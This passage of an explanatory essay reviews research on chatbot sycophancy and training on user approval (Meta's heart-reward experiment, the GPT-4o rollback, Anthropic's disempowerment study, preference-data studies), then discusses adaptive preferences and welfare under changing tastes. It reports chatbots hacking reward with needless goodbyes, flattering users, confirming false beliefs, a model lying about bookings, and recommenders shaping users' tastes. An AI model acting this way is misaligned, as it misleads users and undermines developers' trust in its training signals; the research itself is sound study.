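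The main weakness of the study by Williams and colleagues is that its users were language models told what to approve of. Williams and colleagues concede that this feedback does not represent real users in every setting, and they call the advice setting unrealistic because harmful choices always turn out well there. They argue that their result holds even if only a small minority of users reward bad answers. This is plausible, since many people like to hear that they are right and few can check what a chatbot did out of sight. Experiments on real people would be expensive and, in a setting like therapy, hard to justify. Wen and colleagues tested real evaluators in the same year and found that training on human feedback could make models better at misleading people about factual and programming questions.

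The experiment shows what training will produce if such users exist and can be identified from what they say. It doesn't estimate how many there are or how reliably real conversations would identify them. Simulated users are also far more generous with ratings than real ones.

### Optimising for hearts

Feedback from real users is scarce. In Meta's AI chatbot, users can press and hold a message to give it a heart, called a love reaction, but only about 0.1% of messages receive one. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a chatbot on these hearts and tested it on the public.

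The researchers chose the heart partly because it was associated with users staying. They looked at users' feedback on their first day with the chatbot and whether they were still active in their second week. A ten-percentage-point increase in the share of replies that got a heart was associated with 8% higher odds of staying, compared with 5% for a thumbs up. This is a correlation among users of existing models, and people who planned to keep using the chatbot may simply have given more hearts.

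The researchers then built a reward model from a million examples, each with up to ten turns of conversation, a reply, and a label for whether the reply got a heart. They raised the share of examples with hearts to 10% so that the model had enough to learn from. The model's output, P[Love], estimates the chance that a reply will get a heart. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the average P[Love] on a fixed set of prompts correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts that Meta had recorded, though Meta had not trained any of those versions to win hearts.

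To train new versions, Meta combined P[Love] with two reward models based on annotators' judgements, one for helpfulness and one for safety. It gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3, and varied the weight on P[Love]. Meta randomly assigned users to one of three versions and collected at least a million prompts for each.

| Version | Weight on hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
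|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The gains are small in absolute terms, since the aggressive version's 28% rise from a baseline of about 1,000 hearts per million replies adds about 280. The 95% confidence interval for that rise runs from roughly 19% to 37%, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The moderate version's interval runs from under 1% to 19%. Han and colleagues calculated both intervals as if every prompt were independent, but one person may send many. The uncertainty is therefore probably larger, and the moderate version's gain might not be statistically significant in an analysis that accounted for repeat users.

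The most visible change was a more cheerful tone. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. The chatbot also began to say goodbye for no reason. It answered one greeting by telling the user that it had been nice chatting. In another conversation, the aggressive version repeatedly said "bye" to a user who was typing gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

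The goodbyes came from a pattern in the training data. People often leave a heart as they finish a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. The reward model learned to associate farewells with hearts, and the chatbot then produced farewells because they scored well. Researchers call this reward hacking, meaning that a system raises its score without doing what its designers wanted the score to measure. Han and colleagues also found that P[Love] was poor at telling factual replies from false ones, and that it sometimes scored justified refusals lower because users rarely like being refused.

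Meta's test is good evidence that training on approval raises approval, and that this can have drawbacks. Annotators' standards may differ from what users need, so the fall in the helpfulness score doesn't prove that the moderate version served people worse. The needless goodbyes are a clearer failure. The test's result was the rate of hearts, so it can't establish whether people got better answers or felt better because of the extra cheer. The earlier correlation between hearts and staying doesn't settle this either, since a goodbye that attracts a heart may also end a conversation the user wanted to continue.

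### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI met a more serious version of this problem with an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that it finished rolling out on Friday 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the new version as flattering users, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging impulsive actions. By Sunday the company had decided the behaviour was unacceptable, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

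The update had added a reward signal based on thumbs up and thumbs down from ChatGPT users. OpenAI already trained its models with several signals, for things such as correctness and safety, and considered the new one useful because a thumbs down usually means that something went wrong. In its early assessment, the update's changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. User feedback can favour agreeable answers, so it probably added to the increase in sycophancy. Meta's test involved a similar trade-off, since giving more weight to hearts left less of the training effort for helpfulness and safety.

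OpenAI released the update after automated evaluations generally looked good and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy, so it had to choose between the testers' impressions and the users' approval. It relied on the users' approval, and later called that the wrong decision.

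An A/B test was a poor safeguard here because it relied on the same kind of evidence as the training. If users give a thumbs up to flattery, a model trained on those ratings will flatter them, and a test that uses the same ratings will then score the flattering model as better. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a post on the rollback, adds that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The company promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

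It is uncertain how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update also changed how the model used its memory of the user and added fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI did not publish a comparison of versions with and without the ratings signal. Its explanation comes from people who could see the training, but it is still their judgement about several changes made together.

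### Thumbs up for risky conversations

The GPT-4o episode involved one unusual model over a few days. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar conflict in ordinary use of Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic, where some of them work.

The study defines a person as disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically hers, or her actions go against her values. Somebody's values are seldom clear from a transcript, so the study mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. A language model rated 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. For example, a conversation has severe potential for distorting the user's beliefs about reality if Claude confirms her delusion about a government plot. It has severe potential for distorting her value judgements if she systematically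 leaves moral questions to Claude, and for distorting her actions if she hands over many decisions across her life.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, distortion of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, which would be 76,000 a day at a hundred million daily conversations. Moderate and severe cases together made up about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% on software development. In cases of reality distortion, the chatbot more often agreed with what users already believed than invented something false.

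Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions had a higher share of thumbs up than average. The pattern held in every subject area, so it doesn't arise only because people rate personal conversations more kindly than technical ones.

The ratings fell only when users noticed that something had gone wrong. Some conversations contained signs that harm had actually happened. For example, users who had sent messages written by Claude sometimes came back to say that they regretted it at once, or that the message "wasn't me". Conversations with signs of distorted actions or value judgements had far fewer thumbs up than average. But conversations in which users had adopted false beliefs were rated above average, and most of these users still held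 the beliefs. Developers can therefore use thumbs-down ratings to find harm that users recognise, but not false beliefs that users are grateful for.

Sharma and colleagues list several limits. A rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful reply. People who choose to leave ratings differ from those who don't. The researchers saw each conversation in isolation, and their automated classifier made mistakes. Someone who confides in a chatbot may rate it highly whatever it says. These limits make it hard to conclude that the risky replies caused the approval, though there is no sign in the data that users generally disliked them.

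### What the preference model rewarded

Whether this approval shapes a chatbot depends on what its developer trains it on. Sharma and colleagues therefore tested a preference model (a reward model fitted to comparisons) that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers.

Researchers wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers, for example by asking for a verdict on a personal matter, and collected 32 answers to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5. They then used best-of-N sampling, in which a preference model scores N answers and the highest-scoring one is kept. A larger N selects more strongly for whatever the preference model rewards. For example, if 40% of the answers were disempowering and N were 4, a preference model that always avoided them would choose one only when all four were disempowering, or 0.4⁴ ≈ 3% of the time. A preference model that always favoured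 them would choose one 1 − 0.6⁴ ≈ 87% of the time, and an indifferent one would do so 40% of the time.

Anthropic's preference model behaved much like the indifferent one. Stronger selection did not change the rate of disempowering answers much. This result is milder than the thumbs data would suggest, but it also means that the preference model gave little protection. The prompts were artificial, and the researchers had chosen them because they tended to produce bad answers. The language model that graded the answers also sometimes classified two answers differently for no apparent reason. The researchers caution that the true effect may be smaller than they measured.

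### How much sycophancy comes from preference data

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, gives a common explanation for sycophancy. People who compare answers tend to prefer those that share their views, the reward model learns to score agreement highly, and reinforcement learning then pushes the chatbot to agree more. Two studies from 2026 suggest that this is at most a partial explanation.

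In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy at successive stages of training in three families of open models. A model first learns to predict ordinary text, then imitates example answers in supervised fine-tuning, and finally learns from comparisons between answers. Three tests measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user objected, agreed with the user's stated opinions, or protected the user's self-image when giving advice.

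Most of the sycophancy was present before the models learned from any comparisons. After supervised fine-tuning, every model's score was already at least 92% of what it was after training on comparisons. Across three models and three tests, training on comparisons raised sycophancy in four of the nine results (by 4.2 percentage points on average), lowered it in four and left it unchanged in one. In the opinions test, models that had learned only to predict text already sided with the user 71 to 72% of the time, compared with about 50% for choosing at random between the two options. The largest late increase, from 82% to 94% in OLMo 3, came after training on comparisons, during training that rewards answers a computer can check.

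Yang and colleagues also found that, in two of the three model families, the supervised fine-tuning examples activated the models' internal representation of sycophancy about as strongly as the comparison data did. There were also many more fine-tuning examples than comparisons. They stress that this evidence suggests but does not prove that the examples caused the behaviour. They conclude that developers' choices of training data may be more responsible for it than people's preferences are.

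Preferences could still enter training at the earlier stage. OpenAI says it fine-tunes on ideal answers written by people or by existing models, and an existing model may already have learned to please. The open models also learned from fixed sets of comparisons. Yang and colleagues' results therefore provide little evidence about repeated training on the reactions of a chatbot's own users, which Williams and colleagues simulated.

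In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) argue that agreeing with a user is sycophantic only when the user's claim calls for correction, so agreeing that Paris is in France, for example, is not sycophantic. The researchers had a language model rate how agreeable the answers were in three large collections of human judgements comparing answers, and whether each user's claim was sound.

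In three datasets, people preferred the more agreeable of two answers somewhat more often than the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, where paid crowdworkers played the user, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, where the annotators came from five countries. In all three, the two answers were most often equally agreeable. In many of the pairs that differed most in agreeableness, agreement was appropriate.

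Optimisation can amplify even small average preferences like these. Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to this win rate alone would score the more agreeable answer about 0.35 points higher, and training a chatbot to raise its score would reward it for agreeing more. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that when the data contain many sound claims, there could be good reasons to reward agreement, but a model could still learn that agreement is rewarded in general.

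The averages also hide the cases that matter most for user approval. When users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, compared with 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Of the three collections, Chatbot Arena most resembles thumbs-up feedback from users, because its voters judge answers to their own questions. Annotators who follow instructions about values may be more likely to reward an unwelcome correction.

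Chatbots can also start agreeing with users more often without further training. Across 14 models, placing a matching profile of the user just before her question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points. OpenAI reported that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, although it had no evidence of a broad effect.

The results fit the view that chatbots become sycophantic early in training and that later feedback strengthens or restrains this tendency, depending on what it rewards. So does OpenAI's account of a primary reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. It seems wrong to blame preference data in general, but the case against training on unfiltered user approval is still fairly strong.

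### How developers use the signals

Han and colleagues argued in 2025 for a shift from annotators' feedback to users' feedback. Another Meta team, Nie, Guan and colleagues, was more cautious in 2026. Their paper, *CharacterFlywheel*, describes 15 versions of the models behind the AI characters that people create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team trained models to predict several reactions, including hearts, thumbs up, thumbs down and whether the user would reply within ten minutes, but found these signals noisy even after extensive filtering. It used only the predictions of a reply and of a thumbs up, to help select training examples, and relied mainly on trained annotators for its reward. The team considers it an open question how to use such signals well in reinforcement learning.

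This caution concerns the quality of the data more than the goal. Nie and colleagues set out to increase engagement, asked annotators to rank answers by how engaging they were, and compared new models with old ones in seven-day A/B tests on the public. Seven of the eight models released after the product's launch increased engagement, by up to 19.4% on a measure of its depth. The reward came from annotators rather than directly from users, but the researchers still measured success by what users did over a week.

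Sharma and colleagues say that the training of AI assistants often includes artificial data generated from written principles, but that human feedback is still central. They would like preference models to reward empowerment explicitly. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend checking how often comparison data reward agreement with unsound claims, and rebalancing the data before training.

### Whether the users changed

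Some people want the agreement that researchers worry about. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied discussions on Reddit's ChatGPT forum from the second half of 2025. Many users found the flattery irritating, and some tested for it by proposing bad business ideas to see whether the chatbot would object. But people dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation often sought affirmation and valued it as support. People who post on such a forum are not typical users, but a thumbs up for a comforting answer may still reflect a real benefit, and a developer can't tell from the rating alone whether it does.

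Approval can therefore rise whether or not users benefit. It rose without a benefit when Llama lied about bookings, and the needless goodbyes at Meta and the flattery in GPT-4o are hard to defend as helping users. All of this could happen without any change in users' preferences. People whose tastes haven't changed can still give more hearts to a warmer reply, and Meta compared separate groups of users, not the same people before and after. OpenAI withdrew its update within days, which left little time for preferences to change. In the simulation, the researchers decided how users would react, so any change in those users would be weak evidence about real ones. Detecting a preference change caused by a chatbot would take an experiment more like the four-week study of relationship-seeking chatbots, in which researchers assigned people at random and asked them afterwards what they wanted.

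The closest example is the Claude users who adopted false beliefs, because their conversations may have helped shape the standards by which they rated them. But many of these users arrived with suspicions and asked Claude to confirm them, and a single transcript can't show what they would have believed without the conversation.

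## Adaptive preferences and satisfied users

A user's approval can also rise because she gets used to what a service offers. Suppose a streaming service offers a quiz show that she rates 4 out of 10, and lacks a historical drama that she would rate 9. A year later, she rates the quiz show 7 and would rate the drama only 5. The learned objective rises by 3 points, although the catalogue has not changed.

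Her adjustment also removes the case for improving the catalogue. At the start, adding the drama would have raised her rating of the best thing available from 4 to 9. A year later, adding it would not raise that rating at all, because she now prefers the quiz show. *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)* explains that a preference is satisfied when the world matches it, and that one can produce the match by changing either the world or the preference. Here, buying the drama at the start adds 5 points to her rating, and waiting for her to adjust adds 3. If the licence costs the company the equivalent of more than 2 points, waiting looks like the better policy.

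Adaptive preferences, as philosophers use the term, are preferences that people form by adjusting to limited options. Philosophers disagree about whether such preferences are defective and, if so, why. The economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker uses the term in a different, formal sense in *Freedom Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*.

### The fox and the grapes

The best-known account is *Sour Grapes*, by the philosopher Jon Elster (1983). Its title comes from the fable of a fox who can't reach some ripe grapes and declares them sour. The fox stops wanting the grapes because he is convinced that he can't have them. Elster argues that this makes it difficult to justify keeping them from him by citing his preferences, even though he is no worse off without them if welfare consists in getting what one wants. The streaming company would have the same difficulty if it defended its catalogue by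 citing the 7.

In his preface to the 2016 edition of Elster's book, Richard Holton identifies two objections to treating the satisfaction of desires as the goal. The first is that if people could adjust to anything, every policy would eventually satisfy them, so the goal would not help anyone choose between policies. Every catalogue would likewise end up with the same ratings, and the company could not use them to choose one. The second is that the fox would have been better off with the grapes, however well he copes without them.

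In Elster's account, people adjust their preferences without being aware of it. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* describes this adjustment as a reaction to cognitive dissonance, in this case the discomfort of wanting something out of reach.

Elster also looked for signs that a preference is autonomous, meaning roughly that the person is in control of how she came to have it. Mongin (1991), in *Rational Choice Theory Considered as Psychology and Moral Philosophy*, discusses two of Elster's criteria. Under the first, we presume autonomy when a person likes something she can't have better than anything she can. The user met this criterion when she ranked the missing drama above everything in the catalogue, and stopped meeting it when the quiz show became her favourite. The second, which Elster put forward tentatively, rules out reversals of strict preference. The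 user fails it too, because she preferred the drama by 5 points and now prefers the quiz show by 2.

The two criteria can conflict. Elster imagines people during the Industrial Revolution who rate their society lower because they can now picture a fairer industrial society. He suggests that this change made them more autonomous. The criterion about the best option supports this view, but Mongin points out that the change violates the criterion about reversals. A company that had trained a system on these people's ratings would have recorded a decline.

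### Learning, habit and planning

The user might have come to prefer the quiz show in other ways, such as by learning the rules and starting to enjoy the strategy, or by getting into the habit of watching it after dinner. Mongin notes that habit and learning look alike to an observer, and gives the example of a farmer who worked in the city and returns nostalgically to the countryside. The farmer may know from experience that country life suits him better, or he may be something like an addict.

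She might also have changed her tastes on purpose, which Elster calls character planning and associates with Stoic and Buddhist philosophies. Suppose she accepts that the drama isn't coming, decides that she would rather enjoy her evenings than resent the catalogue, and looks for what is good in quiz shows. In Elster's terms, a meta-preference has shaped her tastes, whereas a drive shaped the fox's. He also expects the two processes to have different effects. Unplanned adaptation usually lowers a person's opinion of what she can't have, and tends to change her preferences more than her situation requires. Planning can avoid that excess, and tends to raise her opinion of what she can have.

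Alice's request that her assistant refuse future orders for unhealthy food is a different case, which Elster calls precommitment. She restricts her options without trying to change her tastes, as Ulysses did when he had himself tied to the mast so that he could not follow the sirens' song. Mongin adds that even a restriction someone chooses can cause her preferences to adapt in a way she did not choose. If the assistant kept refusing for long enough, Alice might decide that she had never much liked burgers.

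Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, argues that Elster never clearly distinguishes adaptation from planning. A process isn't bad just because it is unconscious, since hunger and tiredness also produce desires without any conscious decision. A process also isn't good just because a meta-preference guides it. Colburn cites Marilyn Friedman's example of a woman brought up to want to be an obedient wife. She doesn't want to wash the dishes, and she wishes she had no such disobedient desires. Her meta-preference may itself be an adaptation to a society that offers independent women very little. A system that asked her which preferences she wanted to have, and relied on her answer, would favor the ones her upbringing taught her to want.

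Colburn's alternative is a test for covert influence. A preference is covertly influenced if its true explanation can hold only while the person is unaware of it. The fox can't sincerely think "these grapes are sour, and I believe so only because I can't reach them". The user who has adapted without noticing is in the same position if she believes she simply finds the drama dull. The user who planned the change knows why she made it, so her preference passes the test.

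Bovens (1992), in *Sour grapes and character planning*, argues that character planning leaves a person with coherent preferences and sour grapes does not. According to Colburn, Bovens thinks the fox changes his attitude to one particular thing without reconsidering the kind of thing it is, while someone who plans her character can revise the reasons behind her ranking. A user who still loves slow, carefully researched dramas but dismisses only the one she can't get would fit the fox's pattern. Colburn agrees with critics that this account overlooks some important forms of adaptation.

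### Contentment under deprivation

The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum worry more about using contentment to measure how people are doing than about how preferences form. In their introduction to the collection *Utilitarianism and beyond*, Sen and Williams (1982) argue that something can be valuable even if nobody desires it. People under a severely oppressive regime may lack the courage to desire freedom, or may not think to desire it because of inexperience or social conditioning.

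Sen's best-known evidence is a health survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. Nearly half of the widowers described their health as poor or indifferent, compared with 2.5% of the widows, although widows were a particularly deprived group. Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), describes malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh whose village had no reliable clean water. Before a government programme encouraged them to discuss their situation, they apparently felt no anger about it and did not think of themselves as malnourished.

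Unlike the fox, these women had not given up an earlier desire. A viewer who has only ever had a poor catalogue might likewise rate the quiz show 7 from her first day. Her ratings would stay level, so a company that looked for adaptation by checking whether ratings changed would find nothing.

Sen and Nussbaum propose assessing people's capabilities, meaning what they are really able to do and be. A capability assessment of the streaming service would put the gain at 0, because the user can watch the same things as before. Her enjoyment could still have value, and Breakey, in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, observes that few commentators want to disregard adaptive preferences altogether. Sen and Nussbaum's argument is also strongest for goods such as health, nutrition and freedom, which arguably matter whether or not a person asks for them, and it is harder to apply to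 historical dramas that a user doesn't want to watch.

### When the person would endorse the change

People adjust to limits all the time, often sensibly. An adult who gave up hoping to be a professional footballer and became a contented coach adapted to what was possible, and few people would call his contentment a mistake. The philosopher Donald Bruckner defends many such preferences as rational and worth pursuing, and proposes using the person's own appraisal to separate the good ones from the bad.

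In *Colburn on Covert Influences*, Bruckner (2011) argues that Colburn has not shown anything to be wrong with a preference just because a covert influence produced it. What caused a preference may differ from what sustains it, and neither has to be what justifies it. Colburn's example, taken from Roger Crisp, is a cinema audience who want ice cream because the film contained single-frame advertisements for it. Suppose one of them learns this, thinks about it, and still wants ice cream because she likes the taste. She now has her own reason to keep the desire, even though the advertisements caused it.

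Bruckner says that the reflection should cover both the content of the preference and the process that formed it. In the streaming example, somebody would have to tell the user that she probably warmed to the quiz show because the drama wasn't available. If she shrugs and says that she is glad she did, her 7 counts in full. If she is annoyed and wants the drama after all, the 7 was a poor guide to her welfare. (Whether developers could collect such judgements and train on them is a practical problem of its own.)

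This test is attractive because it leaves the decision with her, but it depends on the quality of her reflection. Friedman's obedient wife might reflect at length and still endorse her obedience. Requiring the person to know everything about her alternatives would avoid some such cases, but hardly anyone could meet that requirement.

Dorsey (2018), in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring*, argues that if the usual examples of adaptive preferences are problematic, it can't be because the preferences are adaptive. He takes no position on whether the examples are problematic. The women in Andhra Pradesh needed food and clean water, and would have needed them just as much if their contentment had come from a religious conviction or a doctor's bad advice. On Dorsey's view, knowing that the user adapted to the catalogue is not enough to decide whether to discount the 7. That decision would require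 some other fact, such as that she has forgotten what the drama was like.

*The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* answers Dorsey by identifying an error in reasoning that affects only some adaptive preferences. The error is to change the meaning of the reasons behind the new preference. For example, the user might once have wanted television to be "gripping", meaning that it had a complicated plot. She now says she prefers the quiz show because it is more gripping, but she means that the scores are close. She seems to be applying her old standard, but she has replaced it. If she instead says she used to care about plots and now cares about competition, she has adapted without making this error.

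### Who may call a preference defective

Elizabeth Barnes argues in *Disability and Adaptive Preference* (2009) that discounting somebody's stated satisfaction can be insulting as well as mistaken. Some disabled people say they are glad to be as they are, and others dismiss this as adaptation to misfortune. She says this dismissal assumes what it needs to prove, which is that disability makes people worse off. Unless there is independent reason to believe that, the same argument would let anyone disregard the testimony of any group they pity.

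Suppose the user had lost her hearing during the year and had come to love theatre in sign language instead of concert recordings. A system that treated her old rating of 9 as her real preference would keep recommending concert recordings, which would be a form of lock-in. The old rating doesn't have more authority just because it came first or because she had more options when she gave it.

Serene Khader is more willing to call some preferences defective, but she limits which ones and what others may do about them. In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), she calls preferences "inappropriately adaptive" if they are inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, developed in conditions unfavourable to it, and are ones the person might be persuaded to change after scrutinising them and experiencing better conditions. Preferring quiz shows to dramas doesn't threaten anyone's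 basic flourishing, so Khader's account gives no reason to discount the 7. Alice's case is a better candidate for the label because her new diet damages her health.

Khader worries about paternalism, because outsiders who decide that a woman's preferences are adaptive may stop treating her as capable of making decisions. Deprived people often make reasonable bargains. A woman may accept an arrangement at home that she knows is unfair because, if she refused, she would lose support that she and her children need. Khader therefore treats a suspect preference as grounds for talking to the person about what she values, not for overruling her.

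A company would find this hard to imitate. It could ask Alice whether her diet still reflects what she wants, but it can't hold a careful conversation with each of several million users about every taste that might be an adaptation. An automatic rule that gave suspect ratings less weight would be cheaper, but Khader and Barnes warn against this kind of judgement from outside. The company would also have an interest in the outcome, because it could use the same rule to ignore complaints.

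### What the ratings could reveal

The company does not have all the numbers in the example, because its log has the quiz show's ratings rising from 4 to 7 but no ratings of a drama it never carried. Mongin raises the more general problem that Elster's account requires people to evaluate options they can't have and may never have experienced. Standard utilitarianism needs much less information because it compares only how people rated their old situation with how they rate their new one, which in the example gives the user a gain of 3 points.

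Having both sets of ratings would help a little. If the user had only become more generous with her scores, the drama's rating would have risen along with the quiz show's, so its fall from 9 to 5 would suggest that something else had changed. But unnoticed adaptation, deliberate planning and learning could each have produced the same four ratings.

Elster's suggested traces don't settle the matter either. The user only had to like the quiz show as much as the drama to stop feeling deprived, but ended up preferring it by 2 points, which looks like overshooting. But learning could have produced the same change, and Mongin notes that nobody has tested Elster's claim. He adds that the processes often mix. A soldier who asks to go to the front may hope that combat will make him brave, in which case he is using unplanned adaptation as part of a plan to change his character.

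If the company collects comparisons instead of ratings, it loses the other trace, which is whether the user came to value the unavailable option less or the available one more. The drama used to lead the quiz show by 5 points and now trails it by 2, a swing of 7. The drama could have fallen by 7, the quiz show risen by 7, or both moved part of the way. Mongin points out that ordinary utility theory can't express the difference because it has no absolute zero. The Bradley–Terry model has the same limitation.

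The company could learn more by adding the drama for a randomly chosen half of its users. If their ratings of it climbed back towards 9, this would count against habit and learning as explanations, because Elster regards both as irreversible. If the ratings stayed at 5, most of the explanations would remain open. However, the company would have to license the drama to run this experiment, and by then it would have no reason to do so based on its ratings.

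Asking users for their reasons is easier, but it has a weakness that follows from Colburn's definition. Someone who has adapted without noticing will sincerely give the wrong explanation, for example that the drama is dull. The company learns more if it first tells her the likely cause of her preference and then asks whether she still holds it.

### From scarce options to deliberate shaping

In all of these examples, people adjust to limits that were not imposed to change the people themselves. A system that learns to change its users to raise its score is a different kind of cause. Alice's assistant soothed her worries while every healthy meal remained available, so she did not adapt to a shortage of options. Offering her more meals would not help, whereas adding the drama might well help the streaming user.

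The two can be hard to separate in a feed, because the system decides which options a person notices. A drama that is in the catalogue but never appears on her screen is effectively unavailable to her. A recommender could therefore create the scarcity its users adapt to, either as a side effect or because narrower tastes raise its score.

Elster's objection to using the fox's preferences as a justification applies fully here. If a system has produced a user's preference, the user's satisfaction with the result can't show that producing that preference was right. The objection may even be stronger in this case, because the fox's adjustment at least spares him frustration, while the system's influence may only raise its own score.

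Colburn's test also carries over, since he developed it partly from cases of deliberate influence. Besides the ice cream, he discusses Crisp's example of cosmetics advertising that plays on an unconscious desire for adventure. The advertisement would become ridiculous if it openly promised adventure to anyone who wore the product. The test would count a feed's influence as covert if that influence worked only because users believed they had found their new interests themselves. The test would not cover open pressure such as guilt trips.

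Bruckner's defence of adaptive preferences is harder to apply to users of these systems. Making peace with a limit is most clearly sensible when nobody can remove it, as with the footballer's lack of talent. If a company could remove a limit at little cost, it can't justify keeping it by pointing out that users were sensible to accept it. A user could still reflect on a taste that a system gave her and endorse it, but the system may also have influenced the standards she uses to judge it.

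Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, applies Sen and Nussbaum's approach directly to AI systems that shape the preferences they observe. Ruan argues that satisfying a preference the system induced is not equivalent to the flourishing that comes with a commitment someone has reflected on, endorses and can revise. Besides what a person receives, Ruan considers whether the person has meaningful options, understands the relevant consequences, can refuse or leave, can still revise their aims, and has a say in governing the system. The paper is a conceptual proposal and reports no test of these conditions on a product. Some of these conditions are easier to check than whether a taste is authentic. For example, a company can count the steps it takes to leave its service or check whether users can reset their recommendations.

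People sometimes ask others to shape their preferences. Colburn considers someone who has failed to change her own tastes and puts herself in the hands of an expert in covert persuasion. He still counts this as character planning, because she knowingly chose to have hidden methods used on her. Diana could likewise agree to let her AI trainer use nudges she won't notice to get her to exercise. That agreement wouldn't cover giving her a taste for the trainer's premium subscription, even if she later rated the subscription highly too.

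## Measuring welfare when tastes change

If a trainer gives Diana a taste for its premium subscription, her later rating of the subscription reflects a standard that the trainer supplied. Economists face the same problem when they measure welfare by how far people get what they prefer, because many choices change the chooser's preferences. In *Freedom Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*, Carl Christian von Weizsäcker compares such a measure to a ruler whose length depends on the table it measures. He thinks this is why economists have held so firmly to the assumption that tastes are fixed. In 1977, George Stigler and Gary Becker defended an extreme version of this assumption, proposing that everyone has the same tastes and that these never change.

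### One choice and two tastes

Suppose a listener can subscribe for a year to a classical music service (A) or a jazz service (B). She now has taste 1, under which A scores 6 points and B scores 4. A year of classical music would not change her taste, but a year of jazz would change it to taste 2, under which A scores 3 points and B scores 8.

| | A (classical) | B (jazz) |
|---|---|---|
| Taste 1 | 6 | 4 |
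| Taste 2 | 3 | 8 |
| Taste 2 on half the scale | 1.5 | 4 |

If she chooses A, she will still have taste 1 at the end of the year and will be glad she did not choose B. If she chooses B, she will have taste 2 and will be glad she did not choose A. If asked afterwards, she would say she had chosen well in either case.

The satisfaction she would actually get, 6 points from A and 8 from B, is hard to compare because utility scales have no natural unit or zero. Pettigrew (2018) likens them to temperature scales in *Choosing for Changing Selves*. Multiplying all of a person's utilities by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, describes her preferences equally well, just as Fahrenheit describes the weather as well as Celsius.

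Halving the taste 2 scores therefore changes nothing about what the listener would choose under taste 2. But B now yields 4 points of realised satisfaction while A still yields 6, so A scores higher. Subtracting 3 from both of the original taste 2 scores also puts A ahead, because B then yields 5. We can't tell from her choices which version is correct. Anyone who says that B makes her better off because 8 is more than 6 needs some other reason to think that the two tastes share a unit and a zero.

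### Judging by the earlier or the later taste

Economists have written about the problem since at least 1953, when John Harsanyi discussed the welfare economics of variable tastes. In 1978, Robert Pollak wrote about endogenous tastes, which depend on a person's circumstances or past consumption. One way to avoid comparing welfare scales across tastes is to judge both options by a single taste.

If we judge by the earlier taste, A wins by 6 points to 4. Rescaling taste 2 doesn't change this result, because the comparison uses only the earlier taste. This method is the economist's counterpart of initial reward, so it can lock in whichever taste the listener starts with. It would also count an education as a loss if the child resisted it and later valued it.

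"Judge by the later taste" can mean scoring both options by taste 2, which favours B by 8 to 3 without any comparison of scales. But taste 2 is her later taste only if she chooses B. If she chooses A, her later taste is taste 1, which favours A. The phrase can also mean scoring both options by the taste she ends up with. Whichever option she chooses then scores higher, so the rule can't help her decide.

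The other is to score each option by the taste it produces, which again requires comparing 8 with 6 on a common scale. Like real-time and final reward, it can also favour making people easier to please.

### Reaching B by small steps

Von Weizsäcker considers a person who prefers A when she is used to A and B when she is used to B. He thinks it would be too conservative for economists to conclude that everyone should stay where they are. Instead, he asks whether she could get from A to B through a series of smaller changes, each an improvement by the taste she has at the time. If she could, and no such series led back from B to A, then B would in one sense be better.

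Suppose there is a mixed service, M, which plays mostly classical music and a little jazz. M scores 7 points under taste 1, so the listener switches from A to M. After some months with M she likes jazz more and prefers B to M, so she switches to B. She has reached B by two improvements, although under taste 1 she would have rejected a direct move from A to B. Each step compares two options under a single taste, so the scales of different tastes don't matter.

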